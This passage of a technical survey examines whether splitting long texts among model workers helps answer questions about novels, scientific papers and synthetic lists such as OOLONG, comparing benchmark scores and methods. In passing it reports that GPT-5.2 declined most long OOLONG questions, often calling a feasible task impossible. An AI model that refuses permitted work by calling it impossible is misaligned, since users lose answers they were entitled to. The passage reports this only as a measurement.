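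The tree's summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, a novel by Yaa Gyasi, keeps some facts and loses others. The main character, Gifty, is a neuroscientist whose brother Nana became addicted to painkillers after a sports injury and died of an overdose. The tree's summary, which readers rated 3 out of 7, includes the injury, the addiction and the overdose, and says that Gifty is working on a doctorate in neuroscience. A reader's own summary adds that she studies how the brains of mice regulate reward and hopes this could lead to a cure for addiction. Without these details, the tree's summary doesn't show how her research relates to her brother.

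The tree also made a mistake that can't be found in any single passage. Its summary first says that Gifty's brother Buzz died of an overdose and later that Nana did, as if they were two people. Raters reported confusion between characters more often than any other problem.

Whether a tree of summaries can answer a question therefore depends on the kind of question. The last column of the table below follows from how the tree works and isn't a measured result.

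| What the question asks about | Example | What a tree of summaries does with it |
|---|---|---|
| A turning point | How does Gifty's brother die? | Usually keeps it, because many passages refer to it |
| A detail in one scene | Which animals does Gifty study? | Usually drops it in one of the layers |
| A feeling that builds up slowly | Is a character growing resentful? | Drops it, because each sign is too small to mention |
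| A fact whose importance appears late | Who was the father of a child conceived decades earlier? | Keeps it only if an early node happened to keep the clue |
| A count | How many times does Bran jump off and run? | Loses it unless each node knows what to count |

The third row is Wu and colleagues' example of a case where splitting up the work might fail altogether. The fourth is the reason they thought mystery novels would be difficult. The counting question comes from NovelQA, another set of questions about novels. Much of OOLONG, a test with questions about transcripts, also involves counting over a whole text. Researchers have tried recursive language models on OOLONG.

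Several of these losses come from summarizing without the question. Wu and colleagues gave the question to every node and asked for the answer or, failing that, a summary of relevant information. By their own judgment, the final output answered 29 of 100 NarrativeQA questions correctly, compared with 10 when the nodes weren't given the question. This method is closer to what Ought meant by factored cognition than plain summarizing. It also needs a complete new tree for every question, which takes over 200 calls to the model.

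An easier fix is to use a lower layer of summaries. A separate model that answered the questions from the summaries just below the top scored 21.0 on Rouge-L, compared with 18.5 when it answered from the top summary. Both scores were far below the 32.0 of a system that retrieved passages from the book.

### Trees compared with whole-book reading

By 2026, models could read most novels in one call, so researchers could compare reading a novel in parts with reading it whole. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) made this comparison with two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on three sets of questions. DetectiveQA is about mystery novels, NovelQA covers very long novels, and LiteraryQA is a cleaned-up version of NarrativeQA. The models answered in their own words, without seeing any options, and another model judged whether the answers were right.

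They compared four ways of reading. One gave the model the whole book, cut off where it exceeded the context window. MemAgent reads the book piece by piece and rewrites a short memory after each one. In Tree of Agents, several workers each have a piece of the book and exchange messages. Ou and Lapata's own method builds a tree of storylines, from broad themes down to single plot threads. The model looks at this tree to decide which scenes to retrieve, and then reads the original text of those scenes. These are the percentages of correct answers:

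| Model and method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, whole book | 30.9 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Smaller model, MemAgent | 27.4 | 40.1 | 52.7 |
| Smaller model, Tree of Agents | 32.7 | 45.7 | 58.3 |
| Smaller model, storyline tree | 35.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Larger model, whole book | 33.7 | 51.8 | 60.2 |
| Larger model, MemAgent | 30.0 | 56.3 | 61.2 |
| Larger model, Tree of Agents | 38.8 | 58.1 | 68.1 |
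| Larger model, storyline tree | 40.3 | 60.3 | 69.2 |

MemAgent, the closest of these methods to summarizing summaries, did worse than whole-book reading in four of the six comparisons. Tree of Agents, the closest to factored cognition, did better in five of the six, and it gained more with the larger model (5 to 8 points). Splitting up the reading can evidently help even when the whole book fits in a model's context window.

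The storyline tree did best everywhere, but the model uses its summaries only to find relevant scenes. The evidence comes from the original scenes, so the model can still see details that the summaries left out. Adding the summaries to the text that the model could retrieve gave no consistent benefit over retrieving scenes alone. The method also isn't a strict test of bounded workers, because the model that answers the question gets the whole storyline tree and up to 200 scenes.

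A model can get most of its score on whole-book questions without reading the whole book. The smaller model scored 31.4 on DetectiveQA and 49.8 on NovelQA when given only the 20 scenes that best matched the question, slightly better than with the full text. The storyline tree scored 4.5 and 1.6 points higher than this single worker.

The NovelQA results by question type fit the pattern of losses above. With the smaller model, the storyline tree answered 67% of questions about plot and 59% of questions about details correctly, compared with 58% and 49% for Tree of Agents. Both got about 30% on questions that combine several pieces of evidence and less than 24% on questions about how often something happens. Ou and Lapata suggest that some questions that combine evidence require complete coverage of the book, which selective reading can't provide.

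Differences of a few points are hard to establish with books. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) tested a small model on thirty novels and compared navigating a graph of the story with compression, retrieval, and reading only the most recent part of the text. The graph method scored 2.6 points higher than compression, 2.1 higher than retrieval and 7.7 higher than recent text, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its accuracy ranged from 0% on some novels to 100% on others. Judging from the reported wins and losses, the test had only about 234 questions, or eight per book. To detect a gain of two or three points, adding novels would help more than writing more questions about the same ones.

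## Questions about scientific papers with answers marked by experts

A scientific paper is about a tenth as long as a novel, but researchers need answers to questions about papers in the course of their work. In 2022 a paper was also too long for a single call to a model. The 208 papers in the question set *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) average about 11,700 tokens, while text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that Ought was using, was limited to 4,096 tokens per call, including its answer. An expert who answers a question about a paper can also mark the paragraphs that support the answer. The experimenter can then check the answer at the root and whether the workers lower down found the right paragraphs.

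### From a blinded trial to one paragraph

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign participants at random to groups called arms. The trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. This usually requires a placebo, which imitates the treatment but lacks its active ingredient. Readers ask about blinding to decide how much to trust a trial, and Ought said in 2022 that such questions take up a large part of researchers' time.

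Ought's example tree starts with the question of whether a study was double-blind. The worker at the root asks whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The worker who gets the question about participants asks whether there was a placebo and whether people could tell they were getting it. Another worker looks for paragraphs about the placebo, and at the bottom of the tree a worker reads a single paragraph and reports whether it states that there was a placebo. A typical reply gives a level of confidence and the most relevant phrases.

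The worker who answers the lowest-level questions needs no medical training, and combining the answers is simple, because a study is double-blind only if both the participants and the researchers are blinded. But searching for the word "placebo" isn't always enough. In one trial, the control group was on a waiting list, and the paper uses the word only to list the lack of a placebo condition among its limitations.

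### Repairing a tree step by step

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought built such trees for Elicit, its research assistant. The team started with a very small tree, ran it on papers with known answers, and looked for the step that caused each error. They then repaired that step and ran the tree again. A program called ICE recorded the input and output of every model call.

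The starting point was Elicit's existing method, in which a small ranking model picked the paragraph that best matched the question and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. For 71% of 48 trials, this method correctly judged whether there was a placebo. In all 14 errors, it missed a placebo. The chosen paragraph contained no sign of a placebo in ten of these trials, and mentioned one without describing it in the other four. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, for example, the ranking model chose a paragraph comparing results in the vitamin C and placebo groups. The placebo, 5% dextrose in water, was described elsewhere in the paper.

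The repaired tree looks for a placebo in two ways. One branch lists the trial's arms, describes each, and checks whether any looks like a placebo and whether participants could tell the arms apart. The other branch checks every paragraph for evidence of whether there was a placebo. It answers no if any paragraph indicates that there was none, and otherwise answers yes if at least one indicates that there was. Together the branches got 98% of the trials right.

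The records showed that nearly all of this gain came from asking the question about every paragraph. The other branch had a faulty node that answered "unclear" whenever it found a placebo arm, because it also inferred that participants might know which arm they were in. It did this even for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin whose placebo came in an identically labelled bottle. The final answer for that trial was correct, so nobody could have found the fault from the score.

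Reppert and colleagues looked for the weak step in answering questions about adherence, meaning how well participants kept to their treatment, by supplying the right paragraphs themselves. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so choosing paragraphs was a large part of the problem, but almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

To choose paragraphs better, they then gave text-davinci-002 one paragraph at a time, measured the probability it assigned to replying that the excerpt doesn't mention the answer, and kept the paragraphs for which this probability was low. The share of relevant paragraphs that reached the answering step rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy rose to 61%. To improve the answers, they added examples written by experts, which showed how much detail to give. Without them, the model might report that compliance was good but leave out that patients took in about 400 kcal a day.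 With the examples, accuracy reached 70%.

These are the results on test questions, in per cent correct. The last column gives the best score without a tree, where there is one:

| Question | Number | Elicit's method | Repaired tree | Simpler method without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71 | 98 | 94 (keyword search) |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25 | 65 | 30 (one call with as much of the paper as fits) |
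| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40 | 70 | not measured |
| What were the arms? | 50 | 55 | 86 | not measured |
| How good was adherence? | 135 | 53 | 70 | 59 (always "not mentioned") |
| Qasper questions | 100 | 38 | 69 | not measured |

The keyword search looks for terms such as "open-label" and "placebo" and uses no language model. It got 45 of the 48 trials right and the tree got 47, so this question leaves almost no room for improvement. Describing the placebo is a better test, although it has only 20 cases. The 59% for adherence is the score of a program that always replies "not mentioned", which is right for the 79 of 135 arms where the papers gave no information on adherence. That score is higher than those of Elicit's method and four of the five intermediate versions of the tree, but the final version scores well above it.

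### Whether the repairs inflate the gain

Someone who keeps correcting a tree on the same questions will eventually fit it to those questions. The usual protection is to develop the tree on one set of papers and score it on another, as was done for the scores above. But the test papers may not have been completely unseen. Before presenting their repairs, Reppert and colleagues list 14 misjudged trials, 15 failed placebo descriptions and 64 wrong adherence answers, which are the errors Elicit's method made on the test questions (29% of 48, 75% of 20 and 47% of 135). Either they studied these errors before making the repairs, or they repeated the diagnosis on the test set when they wrote the paper. But they say the idea for the placebo tree came from reading papers in a separate validation set.

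They also scored seven versions of the adherence method on the test questions and reported the best one as the result. If all seven were equally good and their errors independent, the best would typically score about 6 points above the average by luck. The reported version scored 14 points above the average of the other six, so luck can explain only part of its lead. It was also the best version for experiments and arms.

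Ought corrected the answer key whenever someone noticed a mistake during scoring. People are more likely to check the key's answer when the tree disagrees with it, so these corrections tend to raise the tree's score.

The Qasper questions address these doubts best, because they are about research on language processing instead of medicine, and other people wrote both the questions and the answers. Reppert and colleagues tested the method that had worked best on adherence, along with three weaker versions, on 100 of these questions. The four versions ranked in the same order as before, and the best one scored 69%, against 38% for Elicit's method. A 31-point gap on 100 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

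It is less clear how much of the gain comes from decomposition. Choosing paragraphs better raised the score from 38% to 55%, and adding the experts' examples raised it to 69%. Only choosing paragraphs splits up the reading, and the examples might have helped a single worker just as much. Reppert and colleagues say their trees helped mostly by letting the model make better use of a long text.

### How experts make the answer key

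Two hired workers each answered the trial questions, and a trusted Ought worker then produced the final answers, usually making substantial changes. Reppert and colleagues report strong agreement between human raters on placebos but describe adherence as more subjective.

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Qasper, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers. The 25 people who wrote the questions, all regular readers of such papers, saw only the title and abstract and wrote questions they expected the rest of the paper to answer. Another 51 people then read the papers, answered the questions and marked the evidence for their answers. Because the question writers didn't know the answers, they couldn't build a question around a sentence they had just read.

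The drawback is that nobody checks in advance that a question has one clear answer. When several people answered the same question, they agreed 90% of the time on whether the paper answered it. But only about 10% of the questions were unanswerable, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Dasigi and colleagues examined 273 answers to 100 questions and judged 75.8% of the answers correct. For 98 of the questions, at least one answer was correct.

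A system's score is its best match with any of the reference answers, so a single wrong reference answer need not lower the score, but a system that repeats the mistake gets credit for it. The match is measured by word overlap (F1). People scored 60.9 against each other, which Dasigi and colleagues regard as a lower bound on human performance. Correct answers can score low if they use different words. The version of Ought's method that answered 69% of the questions correctly when judged by meaning scored only 32 F1.

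The people who answered PeerQA's questions had more expertise. The questions come from peer reviews, so the people who asked them had read the paper closely, and the paper's own authors answered nearly all of them. Baumgärtner and colleagues obtained 579 answers this way. Authors are the best available authorities on their papers, but some of their answers contain information that isn't in the paper. Usually there is also no second author's answer to compare, so nobody knows how often two authors would agree.

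Scoring free-text answers adds further errors. Baumgärtner and colleagues looked at the 80 lowest-scoring answers that GPT-3.5 gave when it had the right paragraphs. In 35 cases, the answer was correct and the automatic score was wrong. In another 10, the marked evidence didn't support the author's answer, and only 8 were plain reasoning errors.

### One paragraph, several sections or several papers

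In Qasper, 55.5% of the answers that rest on text alone have evidence in more than one paragraph. In PeerQA, 30% of questions have evidence in separate places. These figures are a rough upper limit on how many questions need findings from different workers, since one worker can easily be given two neighbouring paragraphs. *Visconde* (2022), a system that splits questions for other datasets, didn't split Qasper's because each concerns a single paper. It gave the model the five most relevant paragraphs instead.

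The unanswerable questions are an exception, because a worker can find an answer in one paragraph, but showing that there is none requires checking the whole paper. A tree can do this by giving every paragraph to a worker and concluding that the question is unanswerable if none of them finds an answer. PeerQA has 112 questions marked as unanswerable, which make a useful small test of whether a tree covers the whole paper.

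Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, had experts write LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer had to appear in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. They dropped questions that a person or an AI system could answer from another source. Often a single passage is enough to answer a question, but the answerer has to find it among all published papers.

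The PaperQA2 system searches for papers, cuts them into passages and uses a separate language model call to summarize each of the most promising passages with the question in mind and rate its relevance. A final call answers from the best summaries. This is a shallow tree of bounded workers, and removing the summaries made the system significantly less accurate. But when weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B, wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. Splitting up the reading evidently helps only if each worker is good enough at its part.

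PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly. People who had or were working towards a doctorate answered 67.7% correctly, with about a week, any online tools and payment for correct answers. PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, but 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct, against 73.8% for people. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 101 of the 248 questions after most of the engineering was done, and PaperQA2 did about as well on these as on the 147 older ones. This comparison is a cleaner check for inflated gains than Ought's.

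### Current models with the whole paper in view

As with stories, a tree adds little if one model can read the whole text well. In the PeerQA experiments, most models gave better answers from a few retrieved paragraphs than from the full text. But GPT-4o, the newest and strongest of them, did about as well when it got more of the paper, and better by one measure of correctness.

The older sets leave less and less room to measure improvement. LitQA2 belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of tests of practical biology research. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have come close to perfect scores or passed human level on several parts of the collection. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested several open models and found that they scored below the experts on everything except LitQA2, where search tools raised their scores sharply. Those tools searched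 a library containing all of the LitQA2 papers, which is much easier than searching the whole literature.

Researchers have responded by removing the answer options. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) uses 91 LitQA2 questions this way, which leaves a margin of error of up to 10 points either way. Laurent and colleagues wrote a successor, LitQA3, with 168 open questions. Models scored 26% to 46% lower across the comparable parts of their new collection than on the old one.

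The new questions about figures and tables suit experiments on decomposition well because each comes in three versions. In the first, the model gets only the figure. In the second, it gets the whole paper and must find the figure. In the third, it must also find the paper. The difference between its scores on the first two versions is how much it loses by having to search the paper. A tree that divides the paper among workers could gain at most that much, unless it also reads figures better. The experts had to make sure that the rest of the paper didn't give the answer away, so a worker can't answer from the text alone.

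### What one reader still can't do

Some questions about papers are hard because they require judgment. Laurent and colleagues took 150 studies that experts had excluded from systematic reviews and asked why the experts rejected each one. These questions are similar to the ones about strength of evidence that interested Ought, and the reviews supply the answers. But a study can have several flaws, and an answer that names a real flaw other than the one the experts gave may be marked wrong.

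Others are hard because no single paper contains the answer. *LitTraceQA* (2026) has 29 questions that require several papers and 26 about one paper that the answerer must first find. These are enough to show whether a system works at all but, by the earlier formula, far too few to measure a moderate gain from a tree. More than half of the 55 questions depend on a table or a figure, so workers who see only running text would fail many of them for reasons unrelated to decomposition.

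Looking for contradictions is the clearest case of work too large for one reader. Skarlinski and colleagues had a version of PaperQA2 extract the claims from 93 biology papers, about 35 per paper, and check each against the literature. The system used 14.5 papers per question on LitQA2. If it needs as many per claim, and the papers are as long as PeerQA's, checking one paper means going through about 500 others, or about 6 million tokens. The work is easy to split because each claim can be checked separately.

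The problem is that experts disagree about the answers. Five experts judged whether claims were contradicted, using the same 15 passages for each claim, and pairs of experts gave the same yes-or-no answer only 75.5% of the time on average. The experts agreed with the system on 60.4% of the claims. Some of the disagreement is probably genuine, because a later finding can conflict with an older one that was reasonable in its context.

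Skarlinski and colleagues also made a version with known answers by turning LitQA2 questions into statements, half of them true and half false. The system judged 73% of the statements correctly. Their truth is much less open to dispute, but because they come from LitQA2, one passage is often enough to settle them, and they no longer require weighing many papers against each other.

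## Artificial inputs whose answer is spread over every part

Experts in Skarlinski and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a claim in a biology paper contradicted the literature, which left no firm answer to score against. An experimenter can avoid this by assembling a long text from small items with known labels, because a short program can then calculate the right answer. The experimenter can also choose the text's length and its information density, which is how much of the text an answer depends on and how that amount grows with the text's length.

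### How the work grows with the input

Here is a miniature text in which four people each ask a question:

- User 1: What is the highest waterfall in the United States?
- User 2: Name 11 famous martyrs.
- User 3: What is the capital of Peru?
- User 4: What does the abbreviation AIDS stand for?

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, sort tasks by how the work grows as such a text gets longer. "What did user 4 ask?" is a constant task, because the answer depends on one line even if the list has a million. "How many questions ask for a place?" is linear. The answer here is two, but finding it means checking every line, so doubling the lines doubles the work. "Which pairs of users asked for the same kind of thing?" is quadratic. There are six possible pairs here, and only users 1 and 3 match, but a list of 1,000 users has 499,500 pairs.

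In a linear task, a tree needs a worker for every piece, and every worker's report has to reach the root intact, whereas a constant task needs only the one worker whose piece contains the answer. If the items can only be judged side by side, workers also have to read the pieces in pairs, and a text cut into 100 pieces has 4,950 pairs.

In most older tests with long inputs, the answer depends on a constant amount of text, however long the input is. The standard design hides one sentence, the "needle", in a mass of irrelevant text. RULER (2024) includes several versions of this and other tasks, such as tracing a variable through the text. BABILong (2024) scatters the short template stories of bAbI through novels. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) point out in *OOLONG* that the hidden sentences in such tests come from a different kind of text than their surroundings, which probably makes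 them easier to spot.

RULER leaves almost no room for improvement today. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026), GPT-5.4 was given the full text and scored between 0.93 and 0.95 at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. One part of RULER, which asks for the most common words in a long list, is still hard for a tree of workers because they have to pass their counts upwards. Sandlund's system, whose workers could each hold only 8,000 tokens, scored 1.00 on this part at 10,000 tokens but 0.18 at 320,000, because its workers dropped too much information as they passed results up the tree.

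### Building OOLONG from simple items

OOLONG is a set of linear tasks in two parts. The artificial part, OOLONG-synth, draws on ten existing collections of short labelled texts, including text messages marked as spam or not, news items sorted by topic and app reviews marked as positive or negative. Three of the four miniature questions above come from a collection that sorts questions by the kind of answer, such as a location, a human being or a numeric value. Bertsch and colleagues chose collections that they could label themselves without difficulty.

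One set of tasks uses lists of labeled items, one per line, with the labels removed and a date and user number added to each. The model has to work out the labels and then combine them. Some questions ask how many lines have a certain label or which label is most common. Others ask the same about particular users, or ask about changes over time, such as the month when one label first became more frequent than another. The share of each label in a list is random, so knowing how common spam usually is doesn't help the model. The lists run from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The 400 test questions at each length cover only 16 different lists, so they are less independent than 400 questions on separate lists would be.

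One wrong label can make many answers wrong, because every count includes it. Bertsch and colleagues therefore had two fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every item, and removed the items where neither model's label matched the collection's. One of these was a story about England's footballers that the news collection had filed under "World" instead of "Sports". The screening removed between 0% and 0.635% of each collection. These rates look low for labels that partly come from websites, and a mislabelled item stays in if either model agrees with the wrong label. The screening also removes items that are correctly labelled but hard, which helps, because the difficulty should come from the number of items.

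### What a wrong label costs

If the answer is a number, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error. An exact answer scores 1, an answer off by one scores 0.75, and one off by five scores 0.24. Non-numerical answers have to match exactly.

Suppose a list has 1,000 app reviews, and a model labels 99% of them correctly, so that it makes ten mistakes. If it always mistakes positive reviews for negative ones, its count of positive reviews is ten too low, and it scores 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. If its mistakes go either way at random, most of them cancel out. The typical miss is then about √10, or roughly 3, and a miss of 3 scores 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. (The average over many such lists is higher, about 0.56, because many of the misses are smaller than 3.)

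Two models that are equally accurate on single lines can get very different scores, depending on whether their mistakes mostly go in the same direction. Splitting the list among ten workers changes nothing if each worker makes one mistake in the same direction. A tree can improve the labelling only if workers label more accurately when they see fewer lines.

The answer key has the same problem. If one line in a thousand still had a wrong label after the screening, a perfect reader would score only about 0.8 on average when counting 1,000 lines. Nobody has published an estimate of the score a perfect reader would get on OOLONG.

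Mistakes matter much less when a question asks for a comparison. With the same ten mistakes, a model still correctly says which of two labels is more common unless their counts are within 20 of each other. It may not even need to read the whole list. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model correctly compared two labels in a list of 3,182 lines, even though the step that produced its answer covered at most 1,000 of them. If one label makes up 20% of the lines and the other 15%, a random sample of 1,000 lines puts them in the right order more than 99% of the time. Exact counts are therefore the better test of whether a tree covers the whole input, but the scoring rule makes them noisier.

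### How one reader does on OOLONG

GPT-5 scored 85.6% on lists of 8,000 tokens and 46.4% on lists of 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, fell from 90.9% to 62.4%. When Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label on each line, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models evidently lost most of their points picking out the relevant lines and adding them up. A program can add without mistakes, so a tree that uses one can beat a single reader without understanding the text any better.

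Some of the low scores come from models that gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and often called the task impossible. GPT-5 attempted 83% and so scored higher overall, although GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted (52.8% against 44.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of its output allowance while reasoning on 64% of the questions at this length. If an experimenter uses such a score as the single-worker baseline, a tree can gain a lot just by always giving an answer.

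### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues store the long text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it into the model's context window. They give the model only details such as the text's length and how it begins. The model writes code to print parts of the text, search it or cut it into pieces. The code can also call another model on any piece, for example in a loop over all of them. The model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints, so it has to keep intermediate results in variables.

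Their experiments vary how far the model can delegate. At depth 0 it can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3 the models it calls can get their own Python session and delegate further. GPT-5 ran the top level and the weaker GPT-5-mini did the delegated work, so a gain over GPT-5 alone can't come from stronger helpers.

Three of their tests are relevant here. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, each of which requires a few documents out of 1,000, or 6 to 11 million tokens. The OOLONG test has 50 questions about lists of 131,000 tokens. For OOLONG-Pairs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 new questions about lists of 32,000 tokens, which ask for every pair of users that meets a condition, such as pairs in which both users asked for a number or a place. The score is F1, which here measures how far the list of pairs matches the correct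 one. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no calls to other models (depth 0) | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls (depth 1) | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels (depth 2) | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels (depth 3) | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The score on OOLONG-Pairs rises from 0.1 to 76.0, but 0.1 is a poor baseline because a model without code has to write out every pair itself. In one recorded run on a list of 787 lines, the model found 131 users who met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. At around ten tokens per pair, the answer would be more than twice as long as the list. Code alone, without delegation, accounts for 43.8 points of the 75.9-point rise.

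### Searching a file or delegating the reading

The depth 0 row is the control an experimenter needs here. If a system does about as well at depth 0 as with helpers, the task measures how well the model searches a file.

BrowseComp-Plus is a task of this kind. Delegation raised the score from 88.0 to 91.3, a gain of five questions out of 150. One question asks who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 searched the 1,000 documents for the names of Filipino stews and words like "festival", and found a promising article. It then had another model read the article and return the winner's name, though it could have read the article itself.

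OOLONG requires a model to read the list or delegate the reading, because a simple search can't identify "What two New York Yankee pitchers swapped wives and families?" as a question that asks for human beings. With helpers, the model scored 56.0. Without them, it had to fall back on keyword rules and scored 36.0, below GPT-5 reading the whole list. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a 20-point difference takes about 94 questions in each condition, or fewer if both use the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had 50. If these are the 50 that OOLONG provides for this collection and length, they cover only two lists.

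OOLONG-Pairs measures a mixture of code and delegation, and the models' share of the work grows only linearly with the number of lines, although the length of the answer grows quadratically. Zhang and colleagues ask for a list of all the pairs because a program could often count them without looking at any. But in the recorded run, helper models labelled the lines in batches without comparing any two of them, and a few lines of code then built the pairs in two milliseconds. The model then needlessly repeated the labelling several times and gave a wrong answer. The gain from deeper delegation is also uncertain, because there were only 20 questions and an open model, Qwen3-Coder, scored about the same at every depth (17.3, 23.1, 19.0 and 21.1). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent coding errors, which multiply when helpers write code too.

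The helpers in these experiments weren't tightly bounded either. According to the model's instructions, each helper can read about 500,000 characters, which is probably more than a whole OOLONG list of this length contains. The model therefore probably didn't need to split up the text, although it did.

### The objection that the work comes ready cut

In an OOLONG list, every line is a separate item, the instructions name the possible labels, and the same step works for each line. OOLONG therefore tests whether a system can carry out a split that is obvious from the layout of the text, and success on it is little evidence that the system can find a split that isn't obvious. The worker with the question about frog cells, by contrast, had to think of dividing one volume by another, and finding such a split is probably the hardest part of the large questions Ought had in mind. *LongHarness Bench*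 (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) makes much the same criticism, that a system can label the records independently and add up the results without ever changing its plan because of something it has read.

In *LCM* (2026), the model has to work out little of the split itself. It names a file and writes one instruction, which ordinary software then applies to every entry. Zhang and colleagues also helped their model by suggesting in its instructions that it cut the text into pieces, ask a model about each piece and combine the answers. They found that worked examples of splits in the instructions greatly improved results on OOLONG, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

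Their experiment with LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, shows how much such help matters. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems, the recursive method solved 50.6%, and the recursive method with hints on how to split the problems solved 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the model alone solved 26.0%, the recursive method without hints solved 5.6%, and the recursive method with hints solved 32.0%.

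Bertsch and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that a system that works through a text piece by piece could also solve the needle tests almost trivially, by checking each sentence for the needle. They add that people often upload a long document and ask about it without splitting up the task, so it is useful to know how well a model does this. This is a good defence of OOLONG as a test of single models, which is its main purpose, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who wants to test decomposition.

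Even an obvious split may be hard to carry out. Sandlund gave models only two tools, one for reading a stretch of the text and one for passing a question to a fresh copy of themselves. Untrained models used them badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes tried to read the entire document in one context, even when it was longer than the limit, and sometimes passed the original question to a copy unchanged. Opus 4.6 divided the document, but it built such large trees of copies that one set of 100 questions cost over $300, and it still overcounted the items.

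Even when a text comes in neat lines, finding a decomposition also includes deciding what the workers should report. One of Sandlund's training questions asks how many sections of a text have more sentences with a proper noun than without. A section may stretch over several workers' pieces, so a worker can't just report how many sections in its own piece qualify. It has to report both sentence counts for each section, and the root then adds them up and compares them.

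### Game transcripts with statistics kept by fans

OOLONG's second part, OOLONG-real, is a second response to the objection. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Players describe what their characters do, cast spells and roll dice to see whether they succeed. An episode usually lasts four to five hours. Fans have recorded each episode's rolls and spells on a website, and these records provide the answers to questions such as how many times a character rolled or which spell came second. The inputs range from one episode to 24, or from 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. According to *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), there are 6,072 questions.

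Here, nothing marks where an item begins or ends. In one scene, the players compare the numbers that decide who acts first. They mention many numbers, and one player corrects hers from 21 to 22, but there are only seven rolls. In another scene, a player rolls, learns that he won't get the bonus he expected, takes the move back and rolls again, which correctly counts as one roll. If the text is split between his two attempts, two careful workers will each report one roll, and the root will count two.

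In Sandlund's system, each worker is responsible for the items that start in its piece, and reads past the end until the last one is complete. This handles the simplest version of the problem, where an item crosses a boundary, but not a roll that a later remark cancels.

GPT-5 scored 58.7% with one episode and 36.5% with about three episodes (175,000 tokens). Searching doesn't solve these questions. A version of GPT-5 that could search the transcript and run code, in at most five steps, scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 given the full text.

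The show is popular and the fans' statistics are public, so Bertsch and colleagues also checked whether models already know the answers. They gave three models the episode numbers, which the real test omits, but not the transcripts. The best run got 6 of 100 questions right, apparently through lucky guesses.

The answers are less certain than those of the artificial part. Bertsch and colleagues argue that dedicated fans check their work more carefully than paid annotators would, which is plausible, but they don't estimate how many errors remain. The scoring rule is the same, so a perfect reader would score only 0.56 on a question where the fans' count was off by two.

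OOLONG-real therefore better tests whether a system can cope with a text that doesn't come in pieces, while OOLONG-synth better tests whether a tree loses information. With both, experimenters have to watch the limit on how much each worker can read. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents on the game transcripts with a limit of 32,000 tokens but tests them with a limit of 256,000, enough for a single worker to read four average episodes.

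### Replications and newer scores

Three more comparisons from 2026 test recursive language models on OOLONG-synth. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeats the experiment with two open models. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares methods that use GPT-5 on 199 questions of all lengths. Pham and colleagues use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes coding agents, which work on a file with ordinary programming tools.

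| Experiment | Input in tokens | Model with the full text | Recursive method | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, GPT-5 | 1,000 to 4 million | 59.2 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 128,000 | 64 | 78 | 86 |
| Wang, DeepSeek v3.2 | up to 66,000 | 0.0 | 42.1 | not measured |
| Wang, Kimi K2 | up to 66,000 | 86.6 | 60.0 | not measured |

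The recursive method beat the full text in four of the five rows, but Wang's row for DeepSeek shouldn't count. DeepSeek found answers but wrote long explanations where the scoring program expected a fixed format, so its score of 0.0 doesn't measure how well it read. The full-text score in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* is also hard to interpret because four of its thirteen input lengths exceed the 272,000 tokens GPT-5 can take in.

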